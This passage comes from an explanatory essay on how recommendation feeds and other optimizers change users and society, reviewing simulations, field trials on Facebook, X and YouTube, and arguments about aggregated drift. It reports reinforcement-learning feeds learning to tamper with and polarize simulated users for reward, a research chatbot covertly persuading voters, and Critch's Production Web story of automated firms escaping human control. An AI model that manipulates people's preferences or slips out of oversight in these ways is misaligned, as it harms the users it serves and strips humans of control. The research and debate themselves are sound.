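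Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied this possibility in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in the data it later receives, for instance by changing its users. In their simplest test, an agent repeatedly chooses between an action that gives more reward now and one that gives less now but raises the next reward. The researchers trained the agents to maximize only the immediate reward, so an agent that behaved as intended would always choose the first action.

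The next experiment added population-based training, which runs many copies of a learner and periodically replaces the weak performers with altered copies of the strong ones. In some settings, the agents began to give up immediate reward for later reward. Each agent still learned only from immediate reward, but selection favored those whose earlier actions had left them in a better position. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed the same test without any selection between copies.

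Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommendations could change who visited and what the visitors were interested in. Strong outer selection improved performance partly by shifting the users. To counter this, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner no longer faced the consequences of its own actions. Engineers could do something similar on a real platform by randomly reassigning users to different versions of the recommender every day. Many of the users changed by one version would then move to others, whose predictors could benefit equally from the new tastes. The protection would be weaker if all the versions changed people in the same way, because no group would be left for comparison.

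### Russell's claim about predictable users

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that feeds trained to maximize clicks learn to make their users more predictable. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) summarizes his reasoning: a recommender can more easily predict what people will do if it makes them more predictable.

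A recommender system could get more clicks by changing a user's tastes. Suppose a user clicks on half of the cooking posts and half of the political posts they see. The feed gets 0.5 clicks per post whatever it shows. If the user's tastes shift to 90% for politics and 10% for cooking, their average interest across the two topics is still 50%, but a feed that shows only politics now gets 0.9 clicks per post.

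A predictable user helps a feed get clicks only if the user is predictably keen on something the feed can supply. A user who ignores everything is perfectly predictable but gives the feed no clicks. Carroll and colleagues mention two other reasons why some tastes are more valuable to a platform. More content may exist for them, and strong interests may bring more engagement than mild ones.

Russell's argument also depends on an assumption about how developers train the system. Retraining on past records makes a predictor fit its existing users. It does not reward the predictor for making future users easier to predict, unless a longer-term reward or selection between versions adds that incentive. The argument therefore cannot establish how much any particular feed has made its users more predictable.

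### Changing users without an incentive

A feed can also change people as a side effect, even if it gains nothing from the change. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) analyzes a model in which liking an item moves a person's tastes toward it and disliking an item moves them away. The model represents the person's tastes and each item as arrows of equal length. The smaller the angle between them, the more the person likes the item.

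If the feed keeps showing one item, the angle θ changes in a simple way, after a little rearranging of their result:

tan θ after t recommendations = (tan θ at the start) / (1 + η)^t

The constant η sets how strongly each item affects the person. If η = 0.1 and a person barely likes an item, with an affinity of 0.1 where 1 is a perfect match, the affinity rises to 0.7 after 24 recommendations and 0.99 after 48. A person who started with a mild dislike of −0.1 would move just as far in the other direction.

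To get high ratings from such a person, the feed only has to find something the person likes slightly and keep recommending it. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the total shortfall from perfect ratings stays below a fixed limit no matter how long the feed runs. The proof depends on the assumed psychology, and they note evidence that people soon get bored with very similar recommendations, which would work against the effect.

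A feed like this has no incentive to move users toward a particular taste. It strengthens their taste for whatever it happened to show, so a different first choice would have led to a different taste. A system with such an incentive searches for a taste that earns more clicks, and a better search is likely to find one that earns even more. Only this second case resembles steering, in which stronger optimization moves people further toward an outcome.

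### Experiments on simulated users

Evans and Kasirzadeh tested the incentive in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). Their simulated feed used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. They assumed that seeing opposing political views makes people more polarized, an effect Bail and colleagues found among social media users in 2018. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) reports that their simple Q-learning model learned to tamper with its users' preferences when the simulation included this effect. It used early recommendations to polarize the simulated users and later ones to serve the stronger tastes it had produced.

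Nobody had programmed the system to polarize people, so the experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can learn to polarize users when doing so increases its reward. It does not show that real users react strongly enough for polarization to increase the reward. Sparr wrote a follow-up thesis about feeds that designers deliberately reward for manipulation, and he says it is not meant to prove that such manipulation is happening or is even possible with current systems.

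Carroll and colleagues compared short-horizon and long-horizon feeds more directly. They represented tastes and items as directions on a circle. All simulated users began with tastes near 130 degrees and, at each step, adopted tastes they expected the feed to satisfy more easily. The researchers also made users choose less randomly if their tastes were near 80 or 270 degrees, so that a feed could get more reward from users whose tastes had moved there.

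One feed was trained to maximize engagement at the next step, and another to maximize it over the whole interaction. The users' choices were judged by three sets of tastes: those the users had at the time, those they had started with, and those they would have developed if the feed had shown items at random.

| Feed | Judged by tastes at the time | Judged by original tastes | Judged by tastes under a random feed |
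|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon feed got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but what users ended up choosing had no value by their original tastes. The short-horizon feed shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though much less.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a feed could gain from manipulation, and they warn that not every real setting will have this property. They also made users more predictable at certain points on the circle. Russell's claim rests on the same assumption, so the experiment cannot confirm that claim about real people.

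### Can designers penalize the change?

The penalty in the bottom row of the table gives equal weight to how well a feed's choices suit the user's current tastes, the user's original tastes, and the tastes the user would have developed under a random feed. Carroll and colleagues treat random recommendations as a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

The penalty worked well in the simulation, but it reduced engagement by 30% compared with the long-horizon feed that had no penalty. The paper understates this loss by describing it as slight. Compared with the short-sighted feed, engagement fell by only 8%. A company that already uses a short horizon would therefore lose fairly little engagement by adopting the penalized feed, while one that profits from a long horizon would have a strong reason to refuse the penalty.

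A real platform cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from past choices, using 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. A penalized feed trained only against this model scored 15.5 with the simulated users on the sum of the three measures, compared with 3.4 for a feed trained the same way without the penalty. The model's absolute estimates were sometimes far off, such as a total of 8.9 for the original long-horizon feed when the true figure was 6.3, but it still ranked the penalized feed higher.

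In Dean and Morgenstern's model, a feed that is given a user's initial tastes can mix its recommendations so that their effects on those tastes nearly cancel out. The tastes then stay roughly the same, provided that the available content is varied enough.

Ashton and Franklin object that remedies of this kind ignore people's "meta-preferences", which are preferences about their own preferences. A person can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, for example. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. If a feed of recipes changed his mind, a penalty on unusual shifts would count this against the feed, just as it would if the feed had taught him to enjoy quarrels. Ashton and Franklin argue that telling the two cases apart requires knowing users' meta-preferences.

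They suggest that a feed could tell people what it has inferred about their tastes and ask for consent before showing something likely to change them, much as film ratings warn viewers. They concede that a recommender might change users' meta-preferences first, after which users would sincerely approve of the other changes. Meta-preferences are probably more stable than everyday tastes, but nobody knows how hard they would be to shift.

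Carroll, Foote and colleagues studied this problem for AI systems in general in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). In their models, an AI system's actions can change the standard by which a person judges the results. They compared eight definitions of what such a system should aim for and found that each either permitted some unwanted influence or was too cautious to be of much use.

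In the ten-day example, changing the user yields 8 clicks and showing neutral items yields 5, judged by the user's tastes at the time. But if the original user would have clicked on the new items only 0.2 times a day, the total for changing the user is only 2.4 by the original tastes, so the neutral items do better. The changed user might well disagree and be glad about what happened. The difficulty is choosing whose judgment counts, which is a moral decision that more click data cannot settle.

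This objection applies more to penalties than to remedies that remove the incentive. Shortening the horizon, or reassigning users between versions, requires no list of good and bad changes, because either step reduces the reward for changing people in any direction. The feed would still change users by accident, and the company would lose some legitimate benefits of optimizing for the long term, but the system would be less strongly optimized to turn users into whatever kind is most profitable.

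### Evidence from live platforms

Companies can measure whether their products change people. In *Focusing on the Long-term* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang of Google described experiments that showed groups of users different amounts or qualities of search advertising over a long period, then showed every group the same advertising. Any difference that remained between the groups had to come from changes in the users. People who had seen many poor ads had learned to ignore ads, and people who had seen fewer or better ones had become more willing to click. In response, Google halved the number of ads on mobile search.

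As in the ten-day example, the company gave up some clicks at first because changed users would be worth more later. Here the change probably suited the users too, since they saw fewer and better ads. But the experiments concerned a habit of looking at ads, and a person's political views or interests may be much harder to change.

There is less direct evidence for feeds. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders change users' preferences in unwanted or manipulative ways in practice. A later study, reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), found that the posts X's algorithm amplified tended to conflict with users' stated values. That is evidence of a gap between engagement and values, but a feed could produce such a gap without changing anyone's tastes.

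Publishing more code will not answer the question either. Narayanan pointed out in 2023 that a feed's effects depend on the feedback between the algorithm and its users, and that understanding this takes extensive research and experiments. A platform could adapt Google's method by showing two random groups of users different versions of a feed for several months, then switching both groups to the same version and checking whether their choices still differed. To find out whether it gains from the difference, the platform would also have to check which group was now clicking more.

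## How much have recommendation feeds changed people and politics so far?

Feeds strongly affect what people see, and also affect how long they stay. Their measured effects on feelings and political opinions are mostly small, and several large trials detected none. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers changed real users' feeds for one week to six months. Facebook also changed its feed for everyone in 2018, and leaked documents describe what its staff thought the change did.

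### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg changed the goal he gave Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that this was better for well-being than passively watching videos, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in the company's internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave.

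Facebook then had to turn "meaningful" into a number. A like earned a post one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted these points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, a post with 100 likes scored 100 points, while one with ten likes and five significant comments scored 160.

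Staff built the first version in just over a month, according to an internal note that CNN reported. A Facebook spokeswoman replied that the company had done a lot of research and tested several versions, and that likes, comments and shares had counted before. Some of the weights were older. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* reported that emoji reactions had counted five times as much as likes since 2017.

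By Facebook's own measures, the change worked. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users that summer, many said their feeds had become worse.

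Publishers and politicians learned which posts did well under Facebook's new algorithm. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its posts about animals and self-care struggled. His staff felt pressure to make bad content. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

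These accounts come from people with a stake (BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%), and no control group shows what they would have posted otherwise. The outside data also lacks a control group. Insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began before Facebook changed anything, during clashes over Catalan separatism. Nieman Lab reported in 2019 that divisive topics and angry reactions dominated news on Facebook, but added that this content might have risen even without the algorithm. The complaints are still useful evidence, because several parties in different countries independently described the same incentive, and Facebook's data scientists agreed with them.

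The scientists proposed fixes. One part of the score boosted posts that people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on or share. Early tests suggested that reducing this boost for political and health posts helped limit false content, and Facebook reduced it in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it came with a material loss of "meaningful social interactions". A metric meant to represent users' well-being had become a reason to reject a fix intended to help them. In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

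Facebook spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions, and pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is a fair answer to the claim that Facebook created polarization, but not to its staff's narrower complaint that the ranking score rewarded people for making the divisions worse.

### What people see

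Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied how Twitter's algorithm affected what people saw, beyond their own choice of accounts to follow. In February 2023, they used a browser extension to collect the ten posts that the algorithm would have put at the top of the feed for each of 806 users. They also collected the ten latest posts from accounts each user followed. Each user then rated the posts from both sets in random order.

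The results are in standard deviations, a measure of how much posts or people normally vary. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations moves an average case to about the 54th percentile, and a shift of 0.5 moves it to about the 69th. The posts the algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger and 0.24 more hostility toward either the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75.

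Overall, users wanted to see the algorithm's posts very slightly more than the latest posts (0.06), but they wanted to see its political posts less (−0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor guide to which political posts they said they wanted to see.

One drawback of ranking by what users say they want is that it can hide posts from the other political side. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same posts by users' stated preferences, this reduced anger and partisanship, but mainly by removing posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so a platform with thousands might find friendlier posts from opponents.

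Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used a larger collection of posts from X, gathered in the summer of 2023, to compare the first 100 posts that users would see in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. In the algorithmic feed, news organizations' posts were 58% less common, political activists' posts were 27% more common, and entertainment was 22% more common. Conservative posts were 20% more common and liberal posts 3% more common. The average post had 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed.

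Facebook's algorithm has had more mixed effects. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to give some users of both platforms a chronological feed instead of the ranked one during the 2020 US election. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook the chronological feed cut uncivil content by almost half but increased the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds.

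One worry about YouTube was that its recommendations lead people step by step to extreme videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested this with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of them heavy viewers of far-right channels, and had four bots watch the same 60 videos from each history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had chosen. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations by fixed rules, such as always taking the video at the top of the sidebar.

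The bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people did, and the difference was largest for the most partisan viewers. The bots' videos didn't become more extreme over time. When a bot with a far-right history switched to moderate news, far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but they stayed longer on the homepage.

This is good evidence against the rabbit-hole story for YouTube in 2021 and 2022. YouTube had changed its algorithm substantially in 2019, so the result may not hold for earlier years. The experiment with bots also took each person's existing taste as given, so it could not show whether years of recommendations had helped to form that taste.

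### How people feel about their feeds and their opponents

The posts Twitter's algorithm picked made readers feel angrier (by 0.27 standard deviations), worse about their political opponents (0.17), and slightly happier (0.12). Milli and colleagues had expected less anger because they assumed a platform tuned to bring people back would make them feel good. The researchers asked for these reactions right after each post, so the answers don't show whether the anger lasted.

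Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, measured people's feelings while they used the feed and afterward. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X completed the experiment. After three days with their usual feeds, a browser extension reordered some participants' feeds for a week. A language model identified political posts that expressed several kinds of hostility, such as contempt for the other party or support for political violence. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had a control group whose feeds stayed the same.

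Participants rated their warmth toward the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw less hostility ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Anger during browsing also fell by about five points out of 100 for those who saw less hostility and rose by about five for those who saw more. But the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the survey after the experiment.

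The extension removed 91% of participants' exposure to hostile political posts, which had made up about a tenth of their feeds, and warmth rose by two degrees out of 100. Piccardi and colleagues compare this change to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between US parties. The comparison makes the effect sound large partly because the long-term rise has been slow.

A longer trial produced a similar figure. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another did the same but also moved down insults and outrage. The other three added news from reliable outlets, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or posts that went against political stereotypes.

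Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy toward the other side, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

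| Trial | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on hostility between parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological order, Facebook and Instagram | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on or off, X | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down, X | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer toward opponents |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added, X | 1 week | 2.5 degrees colder toward opponents |
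| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, three platforms | Up to 6 months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

The trials that targeted hostile or friendly content found small effects, while those that replaced the whole algorithm with date order found none. This may be because date order changes many things at once. On Facebook, it removed a lot of rude content but let in a lot of unreliable content, and the effects of these two changes may have partly offset each other.

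Hostile posts don't always get more engagement. In Piccardi and colleagues' data, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. Reducing hostility in people's feeds also had no measurable effect on how much they used X. If that holds generally, a platform could make its feed less hostile without people using it much less.

### What people believe

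Meta and outside academics ran the largest trials on political opinion around the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues recruited more than 20,000 users each on Facebook and Instagram and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months. They detected no effect on polarization, knowledge about the election or turnout.

In other experiments by the same partnership, Facebook users who stopped seeing reshared posts got less political news and less content from untrustworthy sources, but their opinions didn't measurably change. Another group saw about a third less content from politically like-minded sources, with no measurable effect on eight attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political ads from some users' feeds for the last six weeks of the campaign had no detectable effects on knowledge, polarization, turnout or views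 of the candidates.

Frances Haugen, the former Meta employee who disclosed the internal documents, objected to the studies' timing in an interview in Stars and Stripes (2023). She argued that by the time the studies ran, Meta had already put some of its most aggressive election safeguards in place, and many users had joined huge groups that would fill a chronological feed with bad content. Michael Wagner, an outside observer of the project, judged the studies rigorous but said Meta had set the agenda in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

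Gauthier and colleagues ran an experiment on X without the company's cooperation and found an effect that the Meta trials could not have detected. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

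Switching the algorithm on moved opinions in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of questions about policy and current news. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. But they were no more likely to call themselves Republicans. Switching the algorithm off changed none of these opinions, even though this part of the trial had about three times as many participants.

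The accounts people follow help explain the difference. Users who got the algorithm began to follow more accounts run by conservative activists. In a chronological feed, these users would see a 60% larger share of posts from conservative accounts than the control group would. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use will still see the accounts they found through it.

The result has weak points. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but these users may also have reacted differently for reasons nobody measured. The part of the trial that found the effect included only about 1,200 people, and the effect appears to come mostly from Republicans and independents. Still, it is the best evidence so far that an ordinary commercial feed can change political opinions, and it makes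 the Meta results less reassuring, since those trials only switched the algorithm off.

Deliberate persuasion is a useful comparison because a feed that maximizes engagement isn't designed to promote a particular opinion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 registered voters used for everyday tasks. After four weeks of normal use, the chatbot began secretly arguing with some of them about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued against each person's view, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening.

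After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Votes for or against a payment of $1,500 a month had shifted by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued with them about the policy. Their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, and their votes shifted by 21 percentage points.

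Velez and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely the subject came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the secretly persuasive chatbot had seen basic income mentioned. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, 40% never saw it mentioned. But rarity can't be the whole explanation. If the entire effect fell on the 60% who saw a mention, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, far below the 0.36 for the open conversation. A passing remark is evidently much weaker than an argument that holds someone's attention. The researchers also measured the larger effect immediately after the open conversation, and some of it may fade.

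The 1-point result probably understates what a deliberately biased feed could do, because a feed can show people a subject they haven't raised themselves. But the 21-point result came from people who were paid to sit through the argument, so it may overstate the effect on people who can scroll to something else.

### How people spend their time

People with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram spent substantially less time there and liked, shared and commented less. Some of that time went to competitors. Iyer reports increases of 2.2 hours on TikTok and 5.6 hours on YouTube over the study period. On X, switching the algorithm on raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, about as much as it moved political opinions.

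Changing what a personalized feed promotes affects time spent much less than switching the feed to date order. The five rankings that Stray and colleagues tested reduced active use by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and increased it by about 19 seconds on X. So ranked feeds hold people's attention better than date order, apparently even without the most divisive posts.

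### The dispute over addiction and harm to the young

Researchers disagree about whether heavy use of social media is an addiction. The World Health Organization's classification of diseases includes gaming disorder but no equivalent diagnosis for social media. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. The economists paid some of them to cut their use for about three weeks, and these people continued to use their phones less after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is a habit. Others got a tool for limiting their own screen time and used it to cut back without being paid. The economists estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

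That is a large share, and it fits the gap Milli and colleagues found between what people do and what they say they want. Skeptics can reply that addiction in the medical sense involves serious harm to a person's life, and that people also lack self-control over snacks and television. The experiment is compatible with both positions because it measured how much people would like to cut back, not whether they were ill.

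The argument about teenagers is more heated and has reached the courts. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression and anxiety since the early 2010s, especially among girls. Reviewing the book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers replied that most studies find small or mixed associations, and that young people who are already struggling may turn to social media more.

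*The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being, a correlation of about 0.06. Critics answer that the figure combines television with social media and girls with boys, and that a weak average association can hide serious harm to a minority.

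Braghieri, Levy and Makarin came closer to showing cause and effect in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022). Facebook reached American colleges at different times from 2004 onward, so the researchers could compare students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that didn't. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. But Facebook reached these colleges before it introduced the News Feed in 2006, so a ranking algorithm can't have caused the harm at the start. The harm may have come from students comparing themselves with each other.

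A committee of the US National Academies concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023) that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, although it recognized that some young people come to harm. Gauthier and colleagues and Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, but the feed trials can't settle the question for adolescents because their participants were adults. An experiment that randomly changed the ranking for teenagers, with consent from them and their parents, would address it much more directly.

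### What trials lasting weeks can miss

A randomized trial can't detect anything that affects both groups equally. Suppose ranking posts by engagement leads every party in a country to campaign more harshly, and this makes all voters ten points more hostile to their opponents. Participants with a chronological feed will hear the same speeches and watch the same television as everyone else. Both groups will be ten points more hostile, so the trial will measure an effect of zero.

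Something like this may have happened in Poland, if the party that turned to negative posts described its reasons correctly. Switching one voter to a chronological feed would not have made that party's posts less negative. The political scientist Kevin Munger makes this objection to the Meta experiments, which could not manipulate the platform's history or its effects on the people who produce content. He therefore rejects headlines suggesting that the experiments cleared Facebook of ruining politics.

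The short length of the experiments is another limit. Joshua Tucker, one of the leaders of the Meta project, told Marketplace that running the study for two years instead of three months might have given a different answer. An effect of 0.01 standard deviations a month would add up to 0.03 over three months, which even a trial with thousands of participants could easily miss. If it kept accumulating for ten years, it would reach 1.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 88th percentile.

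But effects on individuals don't seem to accumulate like that. If the 2.1-degree change that Piccardi and colleagues measured after one week had grown at the same rate for six months, it would have reached about 55 degrees. Stray and colleagues ran their trial for up to six months and found a change of 1.5 degrees. The comparison is rough because they tested different and probably milder rankings, but steady growth would have been hard to miss. Velez and colleagues surveyed their participants every week and saw no clear growth either. The accounts people follow are an exception, because on X they continued to influence what users saw.

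An effect that the trials can't detect could be large, nonexistent or even beneficial, so the trials' limits aren't evidence that feeds have large hidden effects. For example, Facebook's ranking reduced the share of untrustworthy content, so it might have left the public slightly better informed over ten years, and the trials would have missed that too. Showing that feeds transformed a whole society would require other evidence, such as a comparison of regions that got a feed at different times, or a trial that changes the feed for entire towns.

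Simulating a change to a feed takes fewer resources than testing it on users. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models what would happen if every user switched to a chronological feed. Engagement falls by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it rises in about a third of the simulated cases, and attention spreads more evenly over the accounts people already follow. The model tracks retweets, so it can't show how feeds affect opinions, and its results depend on assumptions about how people respond.

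### How large the influence is, and where it points

On the available evidence, an ordinary feed shifts political opinions by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation within a few months, and often by too little to measure. Even a small shift could decide a close election. If a fifth of voters used a feed and it changed how 5% of them voted, it would change 1% of all votes. But an effect of that size would not take away a society's ability to choose its own future.

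The direction of the effect varies with the platform and the outcome measured. X's algorithm favored conservative posts in 2023, and an earlier study found that Twitter favored right-wing content well before Elon Musk bought it. YouTube's recommendations led heavy partisans toward the center. Facebook's ranking showed users more incivility but less from unreliable sources. The closest thing to a common tendency is that Twitter's ranking and Facebook's 2018 score both rewarded anger, as one would expect from a score that counts replies and comments.

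These effects also come from feeds optimized mostly to hold attention. The open conversation in Velez and colleagues' experiment moved opinions about three times as far as seven weeks of X's algorithm, although on a different subject and measured immediately afterward. People's opinions are evidently easier to move than the feed results alone suggest. A feed rewarded for changing a particular opinion might have a considerably larger effect than any feed in these trials, if it could also hold people's attention.

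## Do many separate optimizers push society in one direction or cancel out?

In the last stage of Christiano's story, millions of optimizers with simple goals work against large attempts at reform. Richard Ngo saw no good reason to expect them all to push society in the same direction, and thought they would mostly cancel out. One store's software might raise the price of milk while a rival's cuts it, and one feed might draw people into politics while another gets them hooked on cooking videos.

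### Ten thousand small pushes

Suppose 10,000 systems each push society one unit to the left or right, and a separate coin flip decides each direction. The pushes won't cancel exactly, but the total will typically be only about 100 units, the square root of 10,000. The same holds if the systems can push in many directions instead of two. Ngo would be right about a world like this.

If every system also pushed an extra 0.05 units to the left, the extra pushes would add up to 500 units, five times the typical random total. The same 500 units would result if 5,250 systems pushed left and 4,750 pushed right. Someone who examined a hundred of the systems could easily miss the imbalance.

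| Number of systems | Typical total of the random pushes | Total of the shared pushes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

The random total grows with the square root of the number of systems, while the shared total grows in proportion to the number. If each system has a shared push of c units, the shared total overtakes the random total at 1/c² systems, which is 400 when c is 0.05. A small correction applied to every system adds up in the same way, so a law that moves each one 0.05 units to the right removes all of the shared drift.

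The model assumes all systems are equally strong. If one is as strong as 1,000 others, the typical random total rises from 100 to about 1,005, nearly all of it from that one system. A giant platform could therefore move society even if it had nothing in common with other systems, but the direction would depend on that platform.

### What the systems might have in common

The pursuit of profit could push many separate optimizers in one direction. A feed, a pricing program and an advertising system have different scores, but their owners judge all three by whether they make money. A common interest in profit doesn't guarantee a common direction, since two stores that want the same customers push against each other, which is how markets keep prices down. But effects that benefit both businesses at the public's expense don't cancel. Two video apps that compete for the same evening mostly undo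 each other's gains in viewing time, but each gains when viewers stay up later, so both push people to sleep less. Twitter's ranking and Facebook's 2018 score both rewarded anger, which may be another shared push.

Selection between organizations could also push society in one direction, even if no organization changes its behavior. Christiano gave this answer when Ngo asked where the overall push toward measurable goals would come from. He wrote that people, firms and governments pursue a mixture of goals, and that those pursuing easily measured ones are more successful and so control a growing share of resources. He thinks their main advantage is that they act more coherently and stay on course.

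How fast this happens depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose firms that follow the numbers closely start with 10% of a market, and all other firms grow by 4% a year. The first group needs about 230 years to reach half the market if it grows by 5% a year, and about 24 years if it grows by 14%. Christiano expects AI to make measurable goals easier to pursue relative to other goals, which in this example would widen the one-point gap in growth rates. He does not predict that competition itself will get fiercer.

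People who supply a system's material can also spread its influence. Publishers and political parties changed what they posted to suit Facebook's 2018 score. A video maker who posts the same clip on three apps will probably make the version that does best on the largest one, so the other two apps get clips made for a score they don't use. A rival feed with a better score can't fully cancel this effect, because it can only choose from the clips people make.

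### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes processes that stay on course regardless of which people, firms or machines carry out the steps. One example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people can take the lead and choose the route without changing where the group ends up. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone.

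Critch thinks a process this stable probably contains a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations, as a thermostat does with temperature. Competition can play this role in an economy. A company that automates more slowly than its rivals has higher costs and loses customers, then either catches up or closes. Either way, the economy becomes more automated.

He illustrates the danger with a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions, and they soon let it manage the staff directly. Companies that hold back fall behind. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities start trading among themselves, until as a group they need nothing from outside. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can prove harm in court. By the time people agree that these companies don't serve humanity's interests, the factories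 are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humanity dies out.

Critch tells the story four times and changes who does what:

| Version | What is different |
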